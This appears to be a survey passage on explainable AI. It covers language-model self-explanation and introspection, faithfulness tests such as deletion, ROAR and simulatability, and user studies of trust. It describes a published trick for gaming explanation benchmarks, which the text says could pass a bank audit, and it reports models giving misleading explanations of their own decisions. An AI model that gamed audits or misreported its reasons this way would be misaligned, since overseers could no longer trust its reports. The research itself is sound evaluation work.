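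- **What does this feature respond to?** The model receives a feature direction in place of a word. If the direction is active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". An automated labelling method supplies the training answers.
- **What would this internal change do?** The researchers replace some activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the output changes, and to what.
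- **What would happen without this part of the input?** They delete something, such as a hint that the answer is B, and run the model again.

Li and colleagues looked for privileged access by training several models to explain the same one, Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives their results for feature descriptions. The first score is a judge's rating of how closely descriptions of new features matched the reference labels. The second is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between real activations and those predicted from the description, using complete activations from ordinary text.

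| Source of the description | Match with reference label | Prediction of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with an untrained converter at the start | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pre-trained converter | 74.1 | 33.8 |
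| Label of the most similar feature in the training data | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training clearly helped, and the model explained itself better than a much larger model explained it. With only 0.8 per cent of the training data, it matched the method that reuses the label of the most similar feature. Li and colleagues also found signs of privileged access on the other two kinds of question.

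"Self-explanation" is a slightly loose term for this work, because the researchers trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to explain the unchanged original. The quality of the feature labels is limited by the automated method that produced them.

Singh and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that the model's advantage follows from its architecture. A network can use its own activations directly, whereas another network first has to convert them into its own format. Similarly, people can read their own shorthand more easily than a colleague can, but this doesn't mean they are observing their own minds. The table supports this account, since a better converter greatly improved the 70-billion-parameter model's descriptions, and a closely related model with similar activations did about as well as the model itself.

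The objection applies to the feature descriptions and, to some extent, to the questions about internal changes, since the explaining model receives activations in both. It also applies to natural language autoencoders, which use a copy of the model to describe its activations. It does not explain the advantage on questions about deleted inputs, or the results of Binder and Plunkett, because in those cases the model receives only text and has no activations to convert. Self-simulation could still account for Binder's result and for the advantage on deleted inputs. The objection doesn't apply to concept injection either, because that method doesn't depend on one model explaining another's activations. Concept injection faces a different objection, that models may only detect that something is odd.

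Where the objection succeeds, it affects only whether to call the ability introspection. If a description is accurate because the model reads its own format easily, the bank could still use it.

### Training a model to give its reasons

The bank mainly needs a model that mentions the factors that changed its answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) trains models to do this by inserting words or hints into questions. In one example, the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The model answers "to be helpful", but it might switch to "to take credit" when the word "secretly" is inserted. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly". If the word doesn't change the answer, the explanation should leave it out.

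Cheah and colleagues first used supervised training to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. When the insertions were random words, the correlation between the models' answers and the truth on new test questions rose from −0.013 to 0.537 for Llama3.1-8B and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen3-8B. The models had learned to detect the influence of these words, but they still failed to mention them when they explained their decisions in full.

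The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. An explanation earned 1 point if it mentioned an influential insertion or left out one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise. *Monitorability Is Trainable* instead rewards reasoning text for being informative about the output. The 1-or-0 score is a stricter target because it depends on an experiment that shows whether the insertion had an influence.

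After this training, the correlation between mentioning a random word and being influenced by it was 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. If half the insertions matter and the explanations mention half of all insertions, a correlation of 0.536 means that mention and influence agree in about 77 per cent of cases. The explanations also became shorter, which reduces false mentions but may remove useful context. Some of the improvement may not come from better explanations, because the record of which insertions mattered came from the original model, and training may have shifted the model's decisions towards that record.

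This problem affects any fixed set of training explanations. They describe the model as it was when researchers collected them, so a model might learn to recite the reasons of its former self. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that it often doesn't. They asked models how their answers would change without a particular cue, such as a hint, and trained them on answers obtained by running the original model with and without the cue. The training minimised

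(error in the explanations) + λ × (change from the original behaviour),

where λ sets how strongly to discourage changes in the model's ordinary answers.

Some of those answers changed anyway. Guo and colleagues looked at the cases where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations. In these cases, the trained Qwen3-8B's explanations matched its current behaviour rather than its old behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82 per cent for moral judgements of people's stories, and 63 per cent for decisions to refuse a request. With λ set to 0, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

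The model's explanations also tracked changes in its behaviour that the training explanations did not cover. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions while training it to explain its answers to real ones. It then correctly described how removing a hint would affect its answers to the nonsense questions 90.5 per cent of the time, although it had never trained on explanations of those answers. A model that had not learned the nonsense answers could predict this behaviour only at chance level. The explanations also continued to track the model's behaviour when the researchers mixed in more realistic training material, such as sympathetic conversations that make models more inclined to agree with users.

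In another test, Qwen was trained on explanations from a Llama model whose correct explanations matched Qwen's in only 53 per cent of cases. Qwen still described its own behaviour better than it described Llama's, though its accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent.

Guo and colleagues then looked inside the network for a link between the answers and the explanations. They replaced activations at many points, and the changes that most affected the answer also tended to affect the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the penalty for changed behaviour, the correlation was 0.527. When the trained model reports on its answers, it seems to reuse the computation that produces them. This looks like self-simulation, and Guo and colleagues do not claim that the model is aware of its own computation. The model may work out what it would answer without the hint and report the result, which is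 a true counterfactual but does not explain how the hint had its effect.

That would still help the refused applicant. If the bank trained its model on applications with altered postcodes, the model might report that it would have approved the same application from another address. But the training covers only the factors that somebody thought to vary. When Cheah and colleagues trained Llama on random words and tested it on biased hints, transfer was weak, with a correlation of 0.178, and they found none in the other direction or with Qwen. If the model refused her because of a factor missing from its training, it might go back to citing her debts.

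## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The bank needs a way to tell when its model's stated reasons are wrong. It can't check them against the true rationale, because if it knew that, it wouldn't need the explanation. Asking people to rate the explanations won't work either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, someone who doesn't already understand the model can judge only how plausible an explanation is.

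Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by checking for a measurable property they would expect a faithful explanation to have. For example, deleting the inputs listed in the explanation should change the system's output.

### Three assumptions

Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests in use in 2020 and found three assumptions behind them, which they set out without defending:

- **The model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is then unfaithful if it explains two such models differently. An explanation that can itself make predictions, like a short rule list that summarises a network, is unfaithful if its predictions differ from the network's.
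- **The prediction assumption.** On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if it gives very different explanations for two nearly identical cases with the same outcome.
- **The linearity assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Deleting the parts that an explanation ranks highest should then change the output the most.

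None of these is strictly true. A program that applies the definition of multiplication and a network that has memorised the answer can both output 21. The Florida rule list uses different rules to predict a new charge for a 23-year-old with three prior offences and a 24-year-old with four. In the toy loan model, Ana's high income adds 20 points without low debt and 50 with it.

A test can still be informative where its assumption roughly holds. Jacovi and Goldberg objected that researchers mostly used the tests to produce counterexamples. Every simplified explanation has counterexamples, so they wanted graded measures that would show when a method is faithful enough to be useful. A method might, for example, be faithful enough on film reviews but not on question answering.

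### Deleting what the explanation names

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two scores for explanations that pick out part of an input:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the named parts)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the named parts alone)

Here f(x) is the model's confidence in its original answer. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should lose confidence without the evidence it relied on. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the evidence alone should leave the model about as confident as before.

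The loan model's score can stand in for confidence. Ana scores 70, and deleting a feature means setting it to 0.

| Explanation of Ana's approval | Score without these features | Comprehensiveness | Score with only these features | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 20 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Low debt | 30 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| High income and low debt | 10 | 60 | 70 | 0 |
| All three features | 10 | 60 | 70 | 0 |

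The pair scores best, as it should. But adding "five years with the same employer" to the explanation doesn't lower the score, even though the model ignores that detail, so a method could get a perfect score by naming the whole input. To prevent this, DeYoung and colleagues compare explanations of equal length. They either set the length to the average number of words that human annotators highlighted, or average the results over several lengths from 1 to 50 per cent of the text.

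Deleting the words that LIME ranked highest in film reviews lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for a random ranking. But attention agreed better with the words people had highlighted, scoring 0.417 to LIME's 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement. So the deletion test measures something other than plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues still call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

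### Unnatural inputs and retraining

A film review with a tenth of its words removed is unlike the reviews the model was trained on. If the model's confidence drops, the cause may be the loss of words its prediction depended on, or just the unusual input.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They blanked out a random 90 per cent of the pixels in a standard set of photographs. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on blanked-out photographs reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information was still there.

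Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 30 per cent, with a uniform value.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the ranking.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Only two methods clearly beat it, and both combine the attributions for many noisy copies of the same image.

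Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the test then measures a different network from the one being explained. Suppose again that high income and five years with the same employer always go together in the bank's records. If the bank deletes income and retrains, the new model can use length of employment instead without losing accuracy. ROAR would then rate income as unimportant, even if the original model relied on it heavily. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and they recommend deleting features in stages to look for a sudden drop.

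ROAR can also score an explanation highly for reasons unrelated to the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, hid half of each picture in a set of bird photographs. A retrained network was 71 per cent accurate when they hid scattered random pixels, but only 28 per cent accurate when they hid a single random rectangle, presumably because a rectangle can hide most of a bird. ROAR would therefore score the rectangle much higher, even though neither choice used any information about a network.

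Blurring an attribution map makes its top-ranked pixels clump together. This cannot add information about the model, since blurring uses only the map, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Song and colleagues also prove that a map can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model.

A model's owner can manipulate the test result without retraining the model, because the altered inputs are recognisably unusual. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, added a detector to a film-review classifier. The detector distinguishes whole reviews from reviews with the explanation deleted. Whole reviews go to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations stay the same. For the altered reviews, the system reports almost no confidence in the original answer, as the test requires.

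This raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. With the same trick, randomly highlighted words scored 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME, the best method tested, had scored without it. A bank could use the trick to pass an audit.

A good deletion score shows that the output depends on the parts the explanation names when the tester removes them in one particular way, but not how the model uses those parts on ordinary inputs.

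### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, started from a weaker requirement, which is that an explanation of a network should depend on the network. They tested saliency maps, which show the attribution of each pixel as a picture, in two ways:

- **Random weights.** They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after.
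- **Random labels.** They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. It could do no better than chance on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without training. An outline of a bird is a plausible explanation of the answer "bird", but here it shows nothing about how the network reached that answer.

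Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several layers, the bird was still visible in the map, partly because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel value. But once the top layers were random, the pattern of positive and negative attributions bore almost no resemblance to the original, a change that someone comparing the pictures by eye would have missed.

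These tests can only rule methods out. Plain gradients passed them, but did no better than random on ROAR.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this kind of check to methods that examine a network's activations. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown, because the neuroscientists had made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance.

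The paper's counterpart to the dead salmon is a language network with random weights. When the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, and a simple classifier could use the activations to predict this better than chance. The correlations are mostly flukes that a standard statistical correction would remove. The classifier's success is a more serious problem. Random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so the activations still contain clues to its sentiment. The classifier's success therefore shows that the information is present, but doesn't show that the network computes or uses it.

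The paper also cites evidence that sparse autoencoders, which are used to find readable features in a network's activations, find apparently meaningful features even in untrained language models. Well-labelled features are therefore not enough to show that a method has found something the network learned.

The remedy is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights, and believe the result only if the trained network clearly does better. Twenty random copies are enough to meet the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, because the trained network would have a 1 in 21 chance (4.8 per cent) of ranking first by luck. Researchers can also randomise just one part of the network, or use a partly trained copy, to find out where an effect comes from.

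*The Dead Salmons* calls this a low bar because it doesn't address cases where several incompatible explanations fit a trained network equally well. In the loan model, for example, Carl has a low income and high debts, and either is enough for the bank to refuse him. If a researcher changes only his income or only his debts, the bank still refuses him. Someone who tested one feature at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters.

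Neural networks also contain backups of this kind, so ablating a component the network normally uses may have no effect because another component takes over. Testing combinations of changes can distinguish between some of the rival explanations. Where several remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

### Planting a known rationale

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a model whose rationale they already know. The bank could train a model on artificial applications in which only the postcode decides the outcome and no other feature is correlated with either. If the model correctly decides new applications of this kind, it must be using the postcode, so an explanation that cites debts is wrong.

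*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested saliency maps on pictures that each contained more than one object. One network learned to classify a shape and another a digit, so the correct explanation of the same picture differed between the networks. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed from those of an untrained network. Its earlier failure may therefore have had as much to do with the test images as with the method, since a picture that contains only a bird has little else to highlight.

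Researchers also plant the hints in experiments on language models, but a hint is only part of the model's rationale, so a model that mentions it may still describe the rest incorrectly.

Researchers have to make sure that the model uses what they planted. To check ROAR, Hooker and colleagues created data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. With ROAR, accuracy fell only once the deletions reached the four informative features, as it should. The ordinary deletion test seemed to go wrong, because accuracy fell as soon as the useless features began to be deleted.

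But all 16 features also contained the same random noise. A model fitted to these data can use the 12 "useless" features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. Deleting those 12 disrupts that model, although a retrained model can work without them. The ordinary test arguably identified the features the model used, while ROAR identified the features that contained the answer.

A method that fails to find a well-planted rationale is clearly faulty, but success shows only that it can find rationales of that kind, which are usually much simpler than what a large network learns from real data. In the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) raises the same reservation about recent benchmarks with known answers. Sun also used artificial tasks to check whether highlighted words show how a model used the documents it received, and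 found that methods that did well on faithfulness tests were not necessarily good at showing this.

### Predicting what the model will do next

A faithful explanation should also help someone predict the model's decisions in similar cases. Evaluators can test this property, called simulatability, on any explanation an observer can read, including one a language model gives for its own decisions.

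Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used the following procedure:

1. A language model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a slightly different case. It predicts how the first model will answer the new case.
3. The predictor tries again, this time with the explanation.
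4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The result is the normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Suppose a predictor is right about the bank's model 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30 per cent of the predictor's errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means that the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means that they misled the predictor. When the predictor is already good, a small change in accuracy produces a large change in the gain. For example, a rise from 95 to 96 per cent gives a gain of 0.20.

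Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The datasets covered topics such as diabetes, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas about car crashes. Most of the altered cases were real records that differed from the original in at most two features, so the models were not given inputs with parts removed, as they would be in a deletion test. Five models, including some of the 18, made the predictions.

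Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. The average gain ranged from 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent for diabetes.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue into four men or make it swerve into four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the men died in both cases.

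However, such explanations did not generally hide the use of protected characteristics. In an income-prediction task, changing a person's education or occupation made highly misleading explanations more likely, but changing their sex, race or age did not.

The researchers then replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations were more useful in all five families, even when the other model was stronger:

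| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence of privileged access. The Gemma models tested do not write out reasoning before they answer, so a hidden chain of thought cannot explain the difference in their case. But the table also shows that another model's explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Another model can work out the sort of reason that would lead to a given diagnosis, and that usually helps a predictor. Most of a model's simulatability gain may therefore come from plausible reasoning about the case, so the difference is better evidence than the total gain that the model has reported something about itself.

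Even a large gain doesn't prove that the explanation names the true cause, because causes that usually occur together are harder to separate when the test uses natural cases. Suppose debts tend to be high in the postcodes that the bank's network penalises. An explanation that cites debts would help people predict the network's decisions on real applications, even if the network didn't use debts at all. Comparing two applications with the same debts but different postcodes would reveal the error, but real records may contain few such pairs.

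Mayne and colleagues choose the altered cases without looking at the explanation. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) instead derives its test cases from each explanation's claims. This checks the claims directly, but the paper acknowledges that the test may be easier for an explanation with a few simple claims than for one that describes a broader policy.

### Do these tests suit self-explanations?

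Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for the explanations language models give of themselves. They find that language models violate all three of Jacovi and Goldberg's assumptions.

They argue that the model assumption fails because the same language model can give different answers and explanations when it is run again on the same prompt. Researchers can allow for this by running the model many times. Mayne and colleagues did so for two models and calculated the highest gain any explanations could have achieved, given how inconsistent the answers were. It was 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B, whose actual gain was 35.6 per cent, and 91.0 per cent for Gemma-3-27B, whose actual gain was 34.9 per cent. Randomness accounts for only about a third of Qwen3-32B's shortfall from 100 per cent and about a seventh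 of Gemma-3-27B's.

The prediction assumption fails because removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so two inputs that look the same to a person may not be similar for the model. Researchers can measure this sensitivity too, and if irrelevant rewording changes 5 per cent of a model's answers, a test should count only effects larger than that. The sensitivity is also part of the model's rationale, so if a comma tipped the bank's model towards refusal, an explanation that cites only the applicant's debts is incomplete.

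The objection to the linearity assumption is harder to answer. A language model may keep calling a review positive after someone has deleted every positive word, because it relies on what it learned in training. It may also refuse to answer a garbled prompt, or respond to patterns in text that another model wrote for the test. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that an unchanged answer can be evidence against an explanation that credited the deleted words. Testing with real records avoids garbled text, but such records are available mainly for tasks with a fixed list of features and a choice of answers. Mayne and colleagues regard free-form writing as an unsolved problem for their method.

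Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion because they consider it derived from faithfulness and plausibility. Their criticisms therefore apply more to deletion tests than to prediction tests. They also argue that language models have no access to the processes behind their answers, but the experiments in which models learned to report what had influenced them are evidence against such a general claim.

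### Do the tests agree?

The tests often disagree. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a study of a test that counts how many words someone must delete to reverse a decision. The explanations that did best on that test could have the worst sufficiency scores.

Tests of chains of thought are no more consistent. Sun trained models to do better on one faithfulness test at a time, then evaluated them on the others. Some of the tests edit the written reasoning, while another tries to remove the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's weights. Training on one test did not reliably improve results on the others, even among those that edit the text. Sun concludes that the tests measure different aspects of faithfulness.

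*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose another bank starts everyone at 10 points, adds 40 for a high income, a guarantor or both, and adds 20 for low debt. Dora has all three, so she scores 70.

If the explanation is Dora's high income, its comprehensiveness is 0, because her guarantor would still earn her the 40 points. Its sufficiency is 20, since high income alone gives her 50. If the explanation is her low debt, its comprehensiveness is 20 and its sufficiency is 40. Low debt is therefore the better explanation by comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and high income is the better one by sufficiency, where lower is better. Neither result is mistaken, because comprehensiveness measures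 how many points Dora would lose without an advantage, while sufficiency measures how close that advantage alone would bring her to her full score.

A third test, called infidelity, disagrees with both of them in some cases. It checks whether an attribution correctly predicts how much the output changes when the input does:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)².

Lower infidelity is better, but the result depends on which changes the tester tries. Ana's Shapley values are 35 for income and 25 for low debt. Another possible attribution is 50 and 40, the points she would lose if she lost only that advantage. If the tester removes one advantage at a time, the second attribution has an infidelity of 0, while the Shapley values are off by 15 points each time, an infidelity of 225. If the tester also removes both together, the second attribution predicts a loss of 90 points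 when the actual loss is 60. Averaged over the three changes, its infidelity is 300, against 150 for the Shapley values, so the Shapley values now do better.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because a tester still has to decide which cases to compare, what result counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. They argue that the explanation's purpose should guide these choices.

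In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice listing the "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure proposed by an American bank, which compares possible notices of a fixed length and ranks them by the average contribution of the reasons they list, using a version of Shapley values. They found that the legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices, but that neither the legal setting nor the procedure's mathematical properties determine the others.

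## Testing whether explanations help people

A loan refusal notice can list the true reasons for a decision without helping anyone. The applicant may not understand it, and a loan officer who does still has to judge whether the decision was right. The officer may even accept a bad decision because it came with reasons. Detecting these failures requires experiments with people, because faithfulness tests only compare an explanation with the model.

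### What explanations add to an AI's answer

On average, explanations seem to improve people's decisions only slightly. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. People who received an AI's answer with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people working alone, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received the answer without an explanation. If individual scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these gains are about 5 points and less than 1 point.

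If a bank compared officers who had a model with explanations to officers who had no model, it would therefore mostly measure the benefit of the model's answers. Even 0.09 may be too high. The gain was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that show similar cases.

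This average includes some studies where explanations helped and others where they did harm. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a modest benefit for experts. The 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on other cases) of 79.9 per cent with AI support alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations added. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Haag excluded studies like this one, in which the same people work under both conditions, because practice under one condition can affect results under the next.

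An explanation might also help for reasons unrelated to its content, for instance by making people look at a case for longer. Researchers can check for this by including false explanations. If these help as much as real ones, the content isn't responsible for the benefit. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the researchers shuffled the contributions their system had assigned to different features in ten cases, and showed the results to clinicians without telling them about the shuffling.

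### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluations into three levels by how closely they match real use.

In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task, or part of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and researchers count the errors the doctors catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones written by people. This type of evaluation gives the strongest evidence, but experts' time is expensive.

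A human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simpler task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input, or say what would have to change to get a different output. Such tests are cheaper and can involve more people, but people who can predict a model's output may not make better decisions.

A functionally-grounded evaluation measures some formal property, such as the number of rules in a list, without involving people. Deletion tests are of this kind, as are simulatability tests in which AI models make the predictions. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this kind of evaluation is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property matters. For example, a method that shortens a rule list has not been shown to help anyone until someone has shown that people understand short lists better than long ones.

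### DARPA's five measures

Gunning's 2016 slides for DARPA list five measures of how effective an explanation is. They give few procedural details, but each measure implies something for a participant to do.

| Measure | What a participant does |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Rates how clear and how useful the explanation is |
| Mental model | Describes how the system makes decisions and where it is strong or weak, and predicts what it will do and how to intervene |
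| Task performance | Makes decisions with the system's help, including artificial ones designed to reveal misunderstandings |
| Trust assessment | Decides when to rely on the system in future |
| Correctability | Identifies the system's errors and corrects them |

Gunning marked correctability as "extra credit".

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided roughly 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the other 10,800 worked on their own, for example through the online labour market Mechanical Turk. In a retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (*Applied AI Letters*, 2021) call user studies the gold standard for assessing explanations, but warn that they are hard to design well. They conclude that an evaluation will often need several kinds of measure, and that no single kind of explanation suits every user.

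DARPA had planned to test the teams' systems on common problems, but decided it would learn more from a wide range of problems. Its evaluators instead developed a system for scoring the design of the user studies. The scoring may have improved the studies, but without common problems there was less basis for ranking the techniques.

Researchers still rarely use several measures together. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, their attitudes to the AI and whether they accepted its advice. Without all three, it is hard to tell why an explanation helped or failed.

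### Satisfaction and understanding

People can feel that they understand a model when they don't. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), language models wrote explanations of seven kinds of chart from explainable AI tools. People's ratings of their own understanding rose for all seven, and their trust ratings rose significantly for six. These ratings don't measure whether anyone understood the charts correctly. To test that, a researcher has to ask questions with right and wrong answers, such as what the model will do in a new case.

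Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, did this with 32 students who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. They tested LIME and four other methods on film reviews and on records used to predict people's incomes. One of their tests had four stages:

1. The students studied 16 cases along with the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for new cases.
3. They studied the original 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
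4. They predicted the outputs for the same new cases again.

In a second test, students saw a case and the model's output, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the case. They did this first without an explanation and then with one. In both tests the model was wrong on half of the cases, so students could not do well just by predicting the correct answer.

LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71 per cent. On edited cases, a method that compares each case with a stored example raised accuracy by about 10 points, from 63 per cent. None of the other gains was statistically significant. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, so on average about one would reach significance by chance. Their sample was also too small to rule out moderate benefits from the other methods.

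The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. These ratings did not predict whether a student would get the edited case right. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Students gave some of their highest ratings to a combination of several methods, but it did not clearly improve their accuracy.

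An explanation can be accurate but unhelpful. For example, when the model classified one review as positive, one method named the word "bittersweet" as enough to make that output likely. In the edited review, "teary" replaced this word, and two other words were also changed. The explanation applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it could not help students predict that the output would become negative. The other methods did no better on this review, and only 7 of 13 predictions made with explanations were correct.

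### Trust and warranted reliance

Explanations often make people trust a system more. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, found a positive correlation overall, although results varied widely between studies. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), an earlier survey, reported that only about half of the relevant papers found an increase in trust.

More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Sun gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Sun also measured separately how often people used an AI's predictions and how willing they said they were to rely on it, since the two may differ. To find out whether reliance is warranted, a study has to include cases where the AI is wrong and report the results for those cases separately.

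Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran such a study. In the earlier experiments they reviewed, the AI alone had usually outperformed people working with it, so participants could have done best by copying it. They therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to classify beer and book reviews or answer questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words.

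On beer reviews, people working alone were 82 per cent accurate and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw the words behind the answer reached 88 per cent. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other tasks either. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out. Book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes.

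Better explanations, written by one of the researchers, did not significantly improve participants' accuracy on beer reviews. However, 70 per cent of the participants who saw them said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

Recent experiments have found similar effects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised how often people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect may also depend on the person. In Cau and Spano (2025), when an AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations reduced over-reliance among people who scored low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, but increased it among those who scored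 high.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested explanations written by language models. High-school graduates judged answers to science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the answers. The rates for wrong answers below are derived from the paper's other results.

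| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

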